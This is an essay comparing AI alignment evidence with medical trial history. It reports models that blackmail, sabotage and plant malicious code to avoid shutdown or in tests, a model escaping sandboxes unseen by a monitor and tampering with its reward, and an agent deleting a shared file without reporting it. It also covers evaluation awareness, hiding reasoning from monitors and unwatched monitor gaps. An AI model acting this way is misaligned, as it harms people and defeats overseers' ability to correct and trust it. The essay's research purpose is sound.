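Alignment has a milder case of the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic published fictional scenarios in which models from several companies sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. That model had finished its first stage of training before the scenarios appeared, so it couldn't have learned about them from the web. They tested it on three honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

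To lower the rate, the researchers had Claude generate similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave, and trained the model on them. The rate fell only to 15 percent.

They then generated the answers with added instructions to think about ethics and to work openly within established rules, and they deleted these instructions before training. The answers now explained why the assistant was declining, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens (pieces of words), lowered it to about 1 percent.

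The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations are much less like the test, because the assistant faces no temptation of its own. Yet 3 million tokens of them did as well as the 85 million tokens of honeypots.

Training on imitation honeypots improved the honeypot scores without matching gains on an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the advice conversations produced the best overall audit score of the models compared. As with the heart drugs, the honeypot training improved the measurement it targeted far more than the outcome that measurement stood for. Kutasov and colleagues add that honeypot training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

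The parallel with CAST isn't exact. The heart drugs made patients worse off, whereas the honeypot training mostly failed to help outside the test. The audit is also a second surrogate, not a hard endpoint. It is more trustworthy than the first because nobody had trained on it, but it would lose that advantage if developers began to train on similar situations. The experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers don't know whether the method will keep working on more capable ones.

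The benefit of the training depended heavily on how the advice conversations were produced. A model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution more closely. A model trained on answers without the rewriting misbehaved when tempted 19 percent of the time, almost as often as with no extra training at all. Another company could adopt "ethical advice training" without this step and get almost no benefit.

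Anthropic used the imitation honeypots in two production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which came out about two months later with the newer training. The company had adopted a method that did well on a surrogate, then replaced it with a better one within one or two releases. By contrast, flecainide had been on the American market for four years when CAST stopped. Surrogates that are easy to run probably make AI companies quicker to adopt a weak method, and also quicker to replace it if someone runs a test the method wasn't designed to pass.

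### Evaluation awareness

Another possible explanation for Sonnet 4.5's good scores is that the model recognised the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests but had become much better at recognising them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training.

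A language model processes the whole text of a test and may have learned about tests of that kind from its training data, so it may be able to produce the answers that would pass. A blood pressure reading can go up because a doctor is taking it, which doctors call white-coat hypertension, but the patient's arteries contain no information about the purpose of the trial, so they can't produce whichever reading would get the drug approved.

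The closest medical parallels to a model recognising a test are placebo effects and observation effects. Patients often feel better because they believe they are getting a treatment. Trials give the other group a dummy pill so that both groups have the same belief and its effect cancels out. This method fails with models because if both versions recognise the test, comparing them shows which behaves better in tests, while the developer wants to know which behaves better elsewhere. Hospital staff who wash their hands more carefully when an inspector is in the room are a closer match. Hospitals can send an inspector whom nobody recognises, and AI testers similarly try to make their tests look like real work.

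It is getting harder to keep AI models from recognizing tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed-source families scored highest in its family. Writing style may explain part of this, because every model tended to judge transcripts by Claude as more realistic.

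The evidence is mixed on whether a model that can recognise a test acts differently in one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but it cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that whether a model said it was in a test had little bearing on what it did. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one moved the scores in opposite directions.

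A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result tentative. It may also conflict less with Hsu and Arnesen's findings than it seems to, because a line that mentions agent behaviour reveals part of the objective.

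Anthropic's own measurements don't establish the size of the effect. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to judge whether a model's internal recognition of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect.

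The opposite mistake is also possible. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

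Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or evaluation awareness. If two organisations with unusually good access to the models can't agree on whether a training method worked, a rival company has little reason to adopt it on the basis of the scores. Implementation researchers can usually assume that a treatment works, but an AI company that hesitates to adopt an alignment method may have reasonable doubts about the evidence.

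### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Until recently, testers could often tell whether a model suspected a test by reading its chain of thought. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), another frontier model usually supervises an AI agent by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties this supervision depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

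凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best model could only solve problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when the researchers told them to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

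The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. These tests measured ability, using a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

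In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs. The 7.5 percent bound in the table above uses this figure and assumes that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, which nobody has shown for Mythos 5.2. Testers could measure the 96 percent only because the model wrote down its suspicions. If the next model has similar suspicions but does not write them down, the measured figure will fall and the results will look more trustworthy than they are.

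In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. They found that models with better first-stage training can do more reasoning without writing it out, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. Developers may be able to counteract this with an extra training stage, described by Bakker and Anwar (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in all three test models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to follow. Nobody has yet reported using it on a production model.

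### How evidence expires

In March 2026, OpenAI published a study titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Nine months later, the UK institute found that recent models had less trouble doing this. The OpenAI study could be correct about the models it tested and still be a poor guide to December's models. A company that releases a model every two months would have released four more in between.

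Evidence can also go out of date because people start using models differently. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its data for teaching harmless behaviour consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this was enough while people mainly used models for chat, but not once models worked as agents that could send emails or run programs by themselves. They think this gap in the training largely explains the blackmail. Part of the remedy was to add descriptions of tools to the training chats, which made the honeypot scores improve faster even when the tools were no use for the task.

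A test can also stop being valid after it is published. Once a blackmail scenario is on the web, later models may learn about it in training, and a good score may then show only that they recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose first training stage came before the scenario was published, but a developer who wants to test next year's model can't do that.

The targets of medical treatment can change too. Antibiotics become less effective because using them favours resistant bacteria, and something similar can happen in alignment. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour, training may favour misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect. This is a good reason for Anthropic's decision to search training transcripts with interpretability tools without using the results as a reward.

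The influenza virus changes so quickly that health authorities choose new strains for the vaccine every year. Manufacturers keep the same production process and change the strain, without running a new trial that counts flu cases each time. They can use the antibody response as a surrogate for protection because decades of research have compared it with actual illness. Alignment tests have no comparable record. AI developers could still approve a general method once and rerun a fixed set of checks on each new model, but the checks would only show whether the score had changed. Developers wouldn't know if the score was still a reliable measure of alignment.

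This matters for forecasts because a developer that adopts an alignment method may later drop it. The developer has to decide again with each model generation whether the method still works, and may drop it for good reasons or because nobody had time to repeat the tests.

### What testers can do with a model

Testers of AI models have some advantages over doctors. Doctors need randomised trials partly because they can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point, but testers can make the equivalent comparison on a model. peralice ran the same model on the same task with and without one extra line, so any difference beyond chance variation between runs was due to that line. Järviniemi and colleagues could replay an incident in simulation and vary its details, whereas a pathologist can't replay a patient's death. For short tasks, testers can do thousands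 of such comparisons in hours, while CAST took nearly two years to reveal the danger of two drugs.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers realised that Sonnet 4.5 was recognising their tests, they compared its activations on prompts that mentioned a test with those on prompts that mentioned a real user. Subtracting the difference during a test seemed to stop the model from treating it as one, and they could run their alignment tests again. Nanda stresses that the method was crude compared with earlier, more ambitious interpretability research.

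Such an intervention could also change other things about the model, so it needs checking on a case where the right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a check of this kind by Hua and colleagues. They trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and adjusting its activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Drug researchers can't create a patient with a known hidden disease to find out whether their instruments detect it. The check is limited because a model that learned to hide something by itself may do so differently from one that researchers trained to hide it.

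Developers can also study real use instead of artificial tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training, monitoring of models used inside the company and simulations of deployment alongside its fixed tests. Drug regulators similarly collect reports of side effects after approval, but an AI developer can in principle examine every conversation it keeps. Real use doesn't look like a test, so evaluation awareness is much less of a problem, but monitoring still won't reveal a failure that the monitor can't recognise.

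Most of these advantages belong to the developer. Outsiders can rerun a public model as often as they can afford to, but they need the company's permission to alter its activations, inspect its training or read its users' conversations. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even early access to a finished model isn't enough, because some recent incidents arose much earlier in development. It proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. An American government institute ran CAST on drugs that companies were already selling, so the trial didn't depend on a company granting that kind of access.

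## Rules that were adopted but not carried out

Evaluators with inside access could check whether a developer carries out its methods, as well as whether the methods work. A good method carried out badly can look like one that doesn't work. Medicine's best-studied example of this is a checklist that surgical teams read aloud. Hospitals in many countries adopted it within a few years, and researchers have argued ever since about how much it helps.

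### The checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization launched its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that they gave any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and that they have counted the sponges.

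Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate from 11 to 7 percent. No hospital needed more than a month to introduce the checklist.

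The study had no control group. The researchers decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some theatres because staff would have carried the habit from one to another. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were being studied, though the improvement remained significant after the researchers allowed for whether an observer was in the room.

Even in this study, teams often missed steps. The researchers tracked six steps, such as checking the patient's airway and giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34 percent of patients before the checklist and 57 percent after it.

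These six steps probably don't explain the whole benefit. One hospital completed all six for 94 percent of its patients in both periods, yet its complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Its teams may have talked to one another more, which the researchers couldn't measure, or something unrelated to the checklist may have changed. Another hospital never completed all six, but its complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent, most likely because the share of patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 percent.

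### Ontario and Scotland

The Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 patients from before the change with about 106,000 from after it, in more than 100 hospitals. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

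The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The data (P = 0.13) are consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise, but not with a fall of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

Scotland had a better result. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation between 2000 and 2014. The death rate hardly changed from year to year before 2008, fell quickly while hospitals introduced the checklist from 2008 to 2010, and fell more slowly afterwards. By 2014 it was 0.46 percent, compared with an estimated 0.72 percent if the old trend had continued. There was no similar improvement among hospital patients who did not have an operation.

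Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme that also trained staff, held two national meetings a year, and posted charts in every theatre suite showing how often each theatre used the checklist. Ramsay and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to credit the checklist alone. They also didn't measure how well teams carried it out.

A general improvement in surgery may explain some of the fall. The University of Birmingham's *Global surgical guidelines drive cut in post-surgery deaths* describes a steady decline in deaths after surgery in the National Health Service from 1998 to 2014. The university links the decline to the checklist, but the decline began ten years before the checklist existed.

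### Ticking the box early

*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada in 2011, soon after many hospitals there had adopted the checklist. Most said that teams went through it incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff recorded it as complete when it wasn't. Surgeons were often out of the room, and others talked during it. Many hospitals had announced the checklist by email or memo and offered little training. More than 900 people were invited to take part, so the 51 who did may have had unusually strong opinions.

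For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large teaching hospital in Ontario between 2017 and 2019. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon had made a cut. The last part of the checklist, a short discussion at the end of the operation, rarely took place, but its box was ticked on every form that nurses showed the researchers.

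The hospital's record system made this almost inevitable. The nurse who finished the chart had to confirm the whole checklist, including parts from hours earlier, when another nurse had been on duty. An empty box could come back as an error three weeks later, when nobody remembered the operation. Many nurses believed that the software wouldn't let them enter "no". They also had no authority over the surgeons who were supposed to lead the checks, and some surgeons were rude to anyone who questioned them.

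The hospital had to report only the percentage of operations in which teams used the checklist. Nobody audited the figure, although the province took it into account in funding decisions. The people with the least power in the room therefore produced a number that officials used to judge everyone in it. (The legal side of such requirements is a separate matter, which the section on the law takes up.)

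### Why deaths in Ontario barely fell

Poor fidelity is the obvious explanation for Ontario's result, and the interviews and observations support it, but nobody has shown that deaths fell most in the Ontario hospitals with the most careful teams. A review that Gagliardi and colleagues cite found that hospitals with better adherence were more likely to reduce complications. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary training programme. Hospitals that carry out a checklist well or volunteer for training probably do other things well too, so neither result proves that careful use of the checklist caused the improvement.

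Timing may also have mattered. The Ontario study covered the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist, while the Scottish data covered years, so teams had time to get used to it.

Ontario also had less room for improvement, since its death rate before the checklist was about half the average in the eight hospitals. Four of those hospitals were in rich countries, and there the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. The original study may also have overestimated the benefit, since it had no control group and only included hospitals whose managers supported the project.

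Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies, but that count doesn't resolve this. The exception was a Swiss study in which deaths rose, so the 12 must include Ontario's statistically insignificant change. I think Ontario's results differed from Scotland's partly because of how faithfully surgical teams carried out the checklist. I also think Ontario's deaths would not have halved even if teams had carried it out perfectly.

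A small change in who led the checklist raised completion from 54 to 97 percent in a study described by Gagliardi and colleagues. Each member of the team led the part closest to their own job, instead of leaving it all to the surgeon. Completion was still at that level 18 months later.

### The rule against grading a model's reasoning

AI developers have their own rule that nothing in training should reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, but it is hard to carry out everywhere.

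Developers adopted the rule because the chain of thought is useful for catching misbehaviour. OpenAI gave a model partly written programs and told it to make all their tests pass. A second model, which read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions, was very good at flagging attempts to cheat the tests.

Penalising whatever a monitor detects can teach a model to avoid detection. So can penalties from a grader, the system that scores each attempt during reinforcement learning. If the grader sees the model's reasoning and penalises it for writing that it is going to cheat, the model can raise its score by cheating without writing about it. If the grader sees only the final output, training does not directly reward the model for making its reasoning look better than it is. OpenAI compares this to people being able to think in private without fear of punishment.

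Hiding the reasoning from the grader takes almost no effort and doesn't make the model less useful. But different teams build a company's many training environments, and they have to hide the reasoning correctly in every one.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI broke the rule

In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had broken the rule by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a review by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the larger breach. In about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system that calculated the reward had access to the chain of thought. The fault affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

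Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end of training. The company had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't made clear whether avoiding this was a priority. Anthropic traced the leak it found in 2026 to several misconfigurations in its training software, and added protections against a repeat when it overhauled that software during the April freeze.

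Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the 8 percent fault in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the grader received. A random sample of that size would miss a fault in 8 percent of episodes only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92 to the power of 100). It would miss a fault in one episode in 10,000 about 99 times out of 100, and a reviewer would need to read about 30,000 examples to have a 95 percent chance of finding an affected episode.

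Reading examples works only if the reader knows what to look for. Redwood also suggests an automatic test of whether changing only the reasoning in a transcript changes the reward. It thinks a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

The same review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system to detect such errors and scanning its past training runs. Even Redwood's researchers, who follow these companies closely and talk to their staff, couldn't tell from outside whether OpenAI was keeping to the rule.

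### Did the mistake do any harm?

OpenAI investigated whether the training had made its models' reasoning less informative. It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a general measure of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, which stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on this measure, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

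OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately used graders to put pressure on a model's reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI examined didn't change substantially.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was mainly about rare statements. For example, a model might mention a wish for power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, which is 15 in every million attempts overall. If the grader marked it down only in those cases, the model might learn to leave such statements out, and neither the average scores nor the general measure would change enough for anyone to notice.

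The reviewer put the chance that something like this had happened at roughly 3 percent. It is hard to do more than guess, because the chance depends partly on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. The reviewer also pointed out that the published tests would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

Redwood was harsher about Anthropic, mainly because the errors had happened more than once. It argued that the company's processes weren't reliable enough for the pace of progress it expects, and that a similar mistake with a more dangerous model could be fatal. But it accepted that Anthropic's case for its models' safety didn't rely much on the models' reasoning, so these errors weren't typical of how carefully Anthropic does the work it relies on most.

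Both reviews also suggest that perfect compliance might not be enough. Training that rewards only a model's output can still change its reasoning, because the two aren't completely separate in the model. Developers train new models partly on text from older ones, which can pass on misleading habits. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main reason. As with the checklist in Ontario, better compliance would probably help, but it might help less than people hoped.

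### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic also had lapses in human review. The company uses automated monitors to flag training environments that are broken or reward cheating, and a person then decides what to do about each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Doctors override many of these warnings, often with good reason, such as when a patient has taken the same two drugs together safely for years. But a doctor who sees mostly unhelpful warnings gets into the habit of clicking past them, and may click past one that matters.

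An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 180 of the 900 sound ones. Two-thirds of the flags are then false alarms, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag would usually be right, but would leave all 100 flawed environments in use.

This part of the medical experience carries over well because the cause is the same. As Anthropic's backlog of environments grew, its reviewers had more and more flags to judge. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more accurate. Accuracy probably matters more, because if most flags are still wrong, a stricter rule mainly gives busy reviewers more work, and they may find a way round it, as the nurses did.

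Training in flawed environments can make a model behave badly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the production models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. However, the experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it can't show how much harm a few overlooked ones do among thousands of good ones.

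### Tired people and faulty software

The accidental training on chains of thought resembles the surgical checklist less than the dismissed flags do. The checklist had to be carried out for each patient by staff who were busy, sceptical or afraid of a surgeon. Nothing in either company's disclosure suggests that anyone objected to the rule about reasoning or falsified a form. The software gave graders information they shouldn't have had, and kept doing so until somebody checked. Persuading reluctant staff, which helped in operating theatres, would have done little to fix this.

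Responsibility was divided in both cases. In the Ontario hospital, surgeons led the checks, but nurses were accountable for them. If Redwood's guess is right, any of many teams at Anthropic could break the rule, and nobody was responsible for making sure they all followed it.

AI developers can measure much better than hospitals whether a rule was carried out. A hospital's form records only what a nurse entered, and nobody can go back to last year's operations to hear what the team said. A developer that keeps its training records can check exactly what the grader received, as OpenAI did when it scanned its past runs. But someone has to decide to check those records, whereas a nurse in the theatre at least knows when the discussion didn't happen.

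The failures also spread differently. If surgical teams skip a step in 8 percent of operations, the other 92 percent of patients still get the full benefit. A fault in 8 percent of a model's training goes into a single set of weights, which every user then gets. The harm may be negligible if the training put little pressure on the model to disguise its reasoning, but if the model did learn to disguise it, every copy has the problem.

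For some methods, a small gap can undo most of the benefit. A monitor that misses 1 percent of a model's actions will catch nearly all random mistakes, but a model that has learned which actions go unwatched could misbehave only in those. Redwood makes this point about systems designed to contain untrustworthy models. Surgery doesn't have this problem, because bacteria can't plan infections around the operations in which the team forgot the antibiotics.

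A developer can fix a software fault once and have the fix apply to every future training run, while a hospital has to persuade each team, and then each new member of staff, to follow a rule. But the fix lasts only as long as the software around it stays the same. Anthropic's pipeline changed constantly as teams added environments, and fixing one leak in Opus 4.6 didn't reveal the larger one. A rule is therefore more likely to hold if one shared piece of software enforces it than if every team has to remember it. A forecaster should ask which method a developer uses, because its announcement that it follows the rule will be the same either way.

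Correcting the software also doesn't fix the models already trained with it. A hospital that starts doing its checks properly can give the next patient the full benefit, but a developer would have to repeat the affected training. If it has already trained a successor on the flawed model's output, the successor may have learned the same behavior.

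## Why some developers use a safeguard and others do not

Three comparisons published since July 2026 suggest that frontier developers have not settled on the same alignment methods soon after the methods appeared. It would be reasonable to expect them to, because they read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers, and can each change all their products within days. But when one company repairs its training software, its rivals' models stay as they were.

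### How far apart the developers are

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

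OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Chance can't explain a range that wide, but it may explain the order of the models that cheated least, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

The cheating rates of Google's models alone cover most of the range. Its newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google may have found or adopted better methods between generations. In that case it is catching up, and comparing an older Gemini with a new GPT makes a delay look like a refusal. Or Google may put less effort into the Flash models, its faster and cheaper line. Either way, a forecaster should ask whether Google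 used a method on a particular model, because the answer may differ between models.

In July, the research non-profit FAR.AI compared four developers' safeguards against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the developers had much weaker safeguards than the other two, although the defences they lacked were public and rivals already used them in production.

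The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the eight companies also graded in winter 2025, Meta had risen, four had fallen and three had stayed the same. The top grade was C+ both times, but the lowest fell from D− to F, so the range of grades widened slightly.

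| Developer | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 | Cheating by a recent model in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | D | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

I wouldn't put much weight on the change in grades. The summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades by themselves. The grades also depend a lot on what companies disclose. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, which it might decline to do for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

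The leading companies did converge on one point: the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Copying among a few rivals can therefore spread a lower standard as easily as a higher one.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus argues that better methods alone won't close the gap between the best available practice and what companies do, because developers also need stronger incentives and someone to hold them to account. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including employees of frontier developers, so this view isn't held only by outsiders. But it is the shared opinion of people who met to discuss safety research, and they didn't measure how much each incentive matters.

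### What a score reveals about a method

Gray Swan measured how models behaved, which is only indirect evidence of how their developers trained them. A developer could lower its cheating rate by repairing faulty training environments, by inoculation prompting or by better scoring, so companies with the same score might have used different methods. Companies that used the same method might also get very different scores, depending on how they applied it. Kutasov and colleagues lost nearly all the benefit of their advice conversations when they left out the rewriting step.

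A low cheating rate is some evidence that a developer uses a particular method against cheating, but it does not settle the question. In an invented example, half of all developers use the method. Of those, 70 percent get their cheating rate below 5 percent, as do 30 percent of the others by other means. The chance that a developer with a rate below 5 percent uses the method is then 0.35/(0.35 + 0.15), or 70 percent, up from 50 percent before its rate was known. Death rates would also have been an unreliable guide to which Canadian provinces used the surgical checklist, since Ontario's hospitals adopted it and their death rate barely changed.

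Evaluation awareness further weakens the inference. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. Its 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's test could come partly from good training and partly from recognising the test.

How the labs rank also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor that reads each run and looks for actions outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. When the institute examined cybersecurity tests in July 2026, three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and two Anthropic models in 7.8 and 9.1 percent, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news article. That is the opposite of Gray Swan's order. OpenAI may have improved its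 newer models in between, or its models may cheat more on hacking tasks than on office work. Gray Swan's order also changes with the subject. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

The scores are still some evidence of adoption. The institute thinks that how much a model cheats depends largely on its developer's training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability. A very bad score is more informative than a good one, which could have many causes. If a model fails in a way that a known defence prevents, its developer either doesn't use that defence or has implemented it badly. FAR.AI's result is therefore better evidence about adoption than a low cheating rate would be.

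FAR.AI concludes that weak safeguards are "a choice, not a limit of technology". That seems right about the technology, but FAR.AI also writes that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment. A company that decided today to match them couldn't do so by its next release. The weak safeguards seen in July may therefore be partly due to a late start rather than unwillingness.

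### What the people who decide want from a method

People who have tried to get a method adopted can help explain why a company lacks one, which test results can't show. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the people who decide what goes into a frontier model care whether a method solves a problem they recognise, whether it makes the model worse at other things, how much it adds to the cost of running the model, and how hard it is to build in.

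He thinks academic researchers often neglect the side effects. Suppose a monitor blocks requests for help with cybercrime, and one request in 10,000 is criminal. If the monitor also blocks 1 percent of innocent requests, it will block about 100 innocent requests for every criminal one, even if it never misses a criminal request. No product team would use such a monitor, though a paper can report that it is 99 percent accurate.

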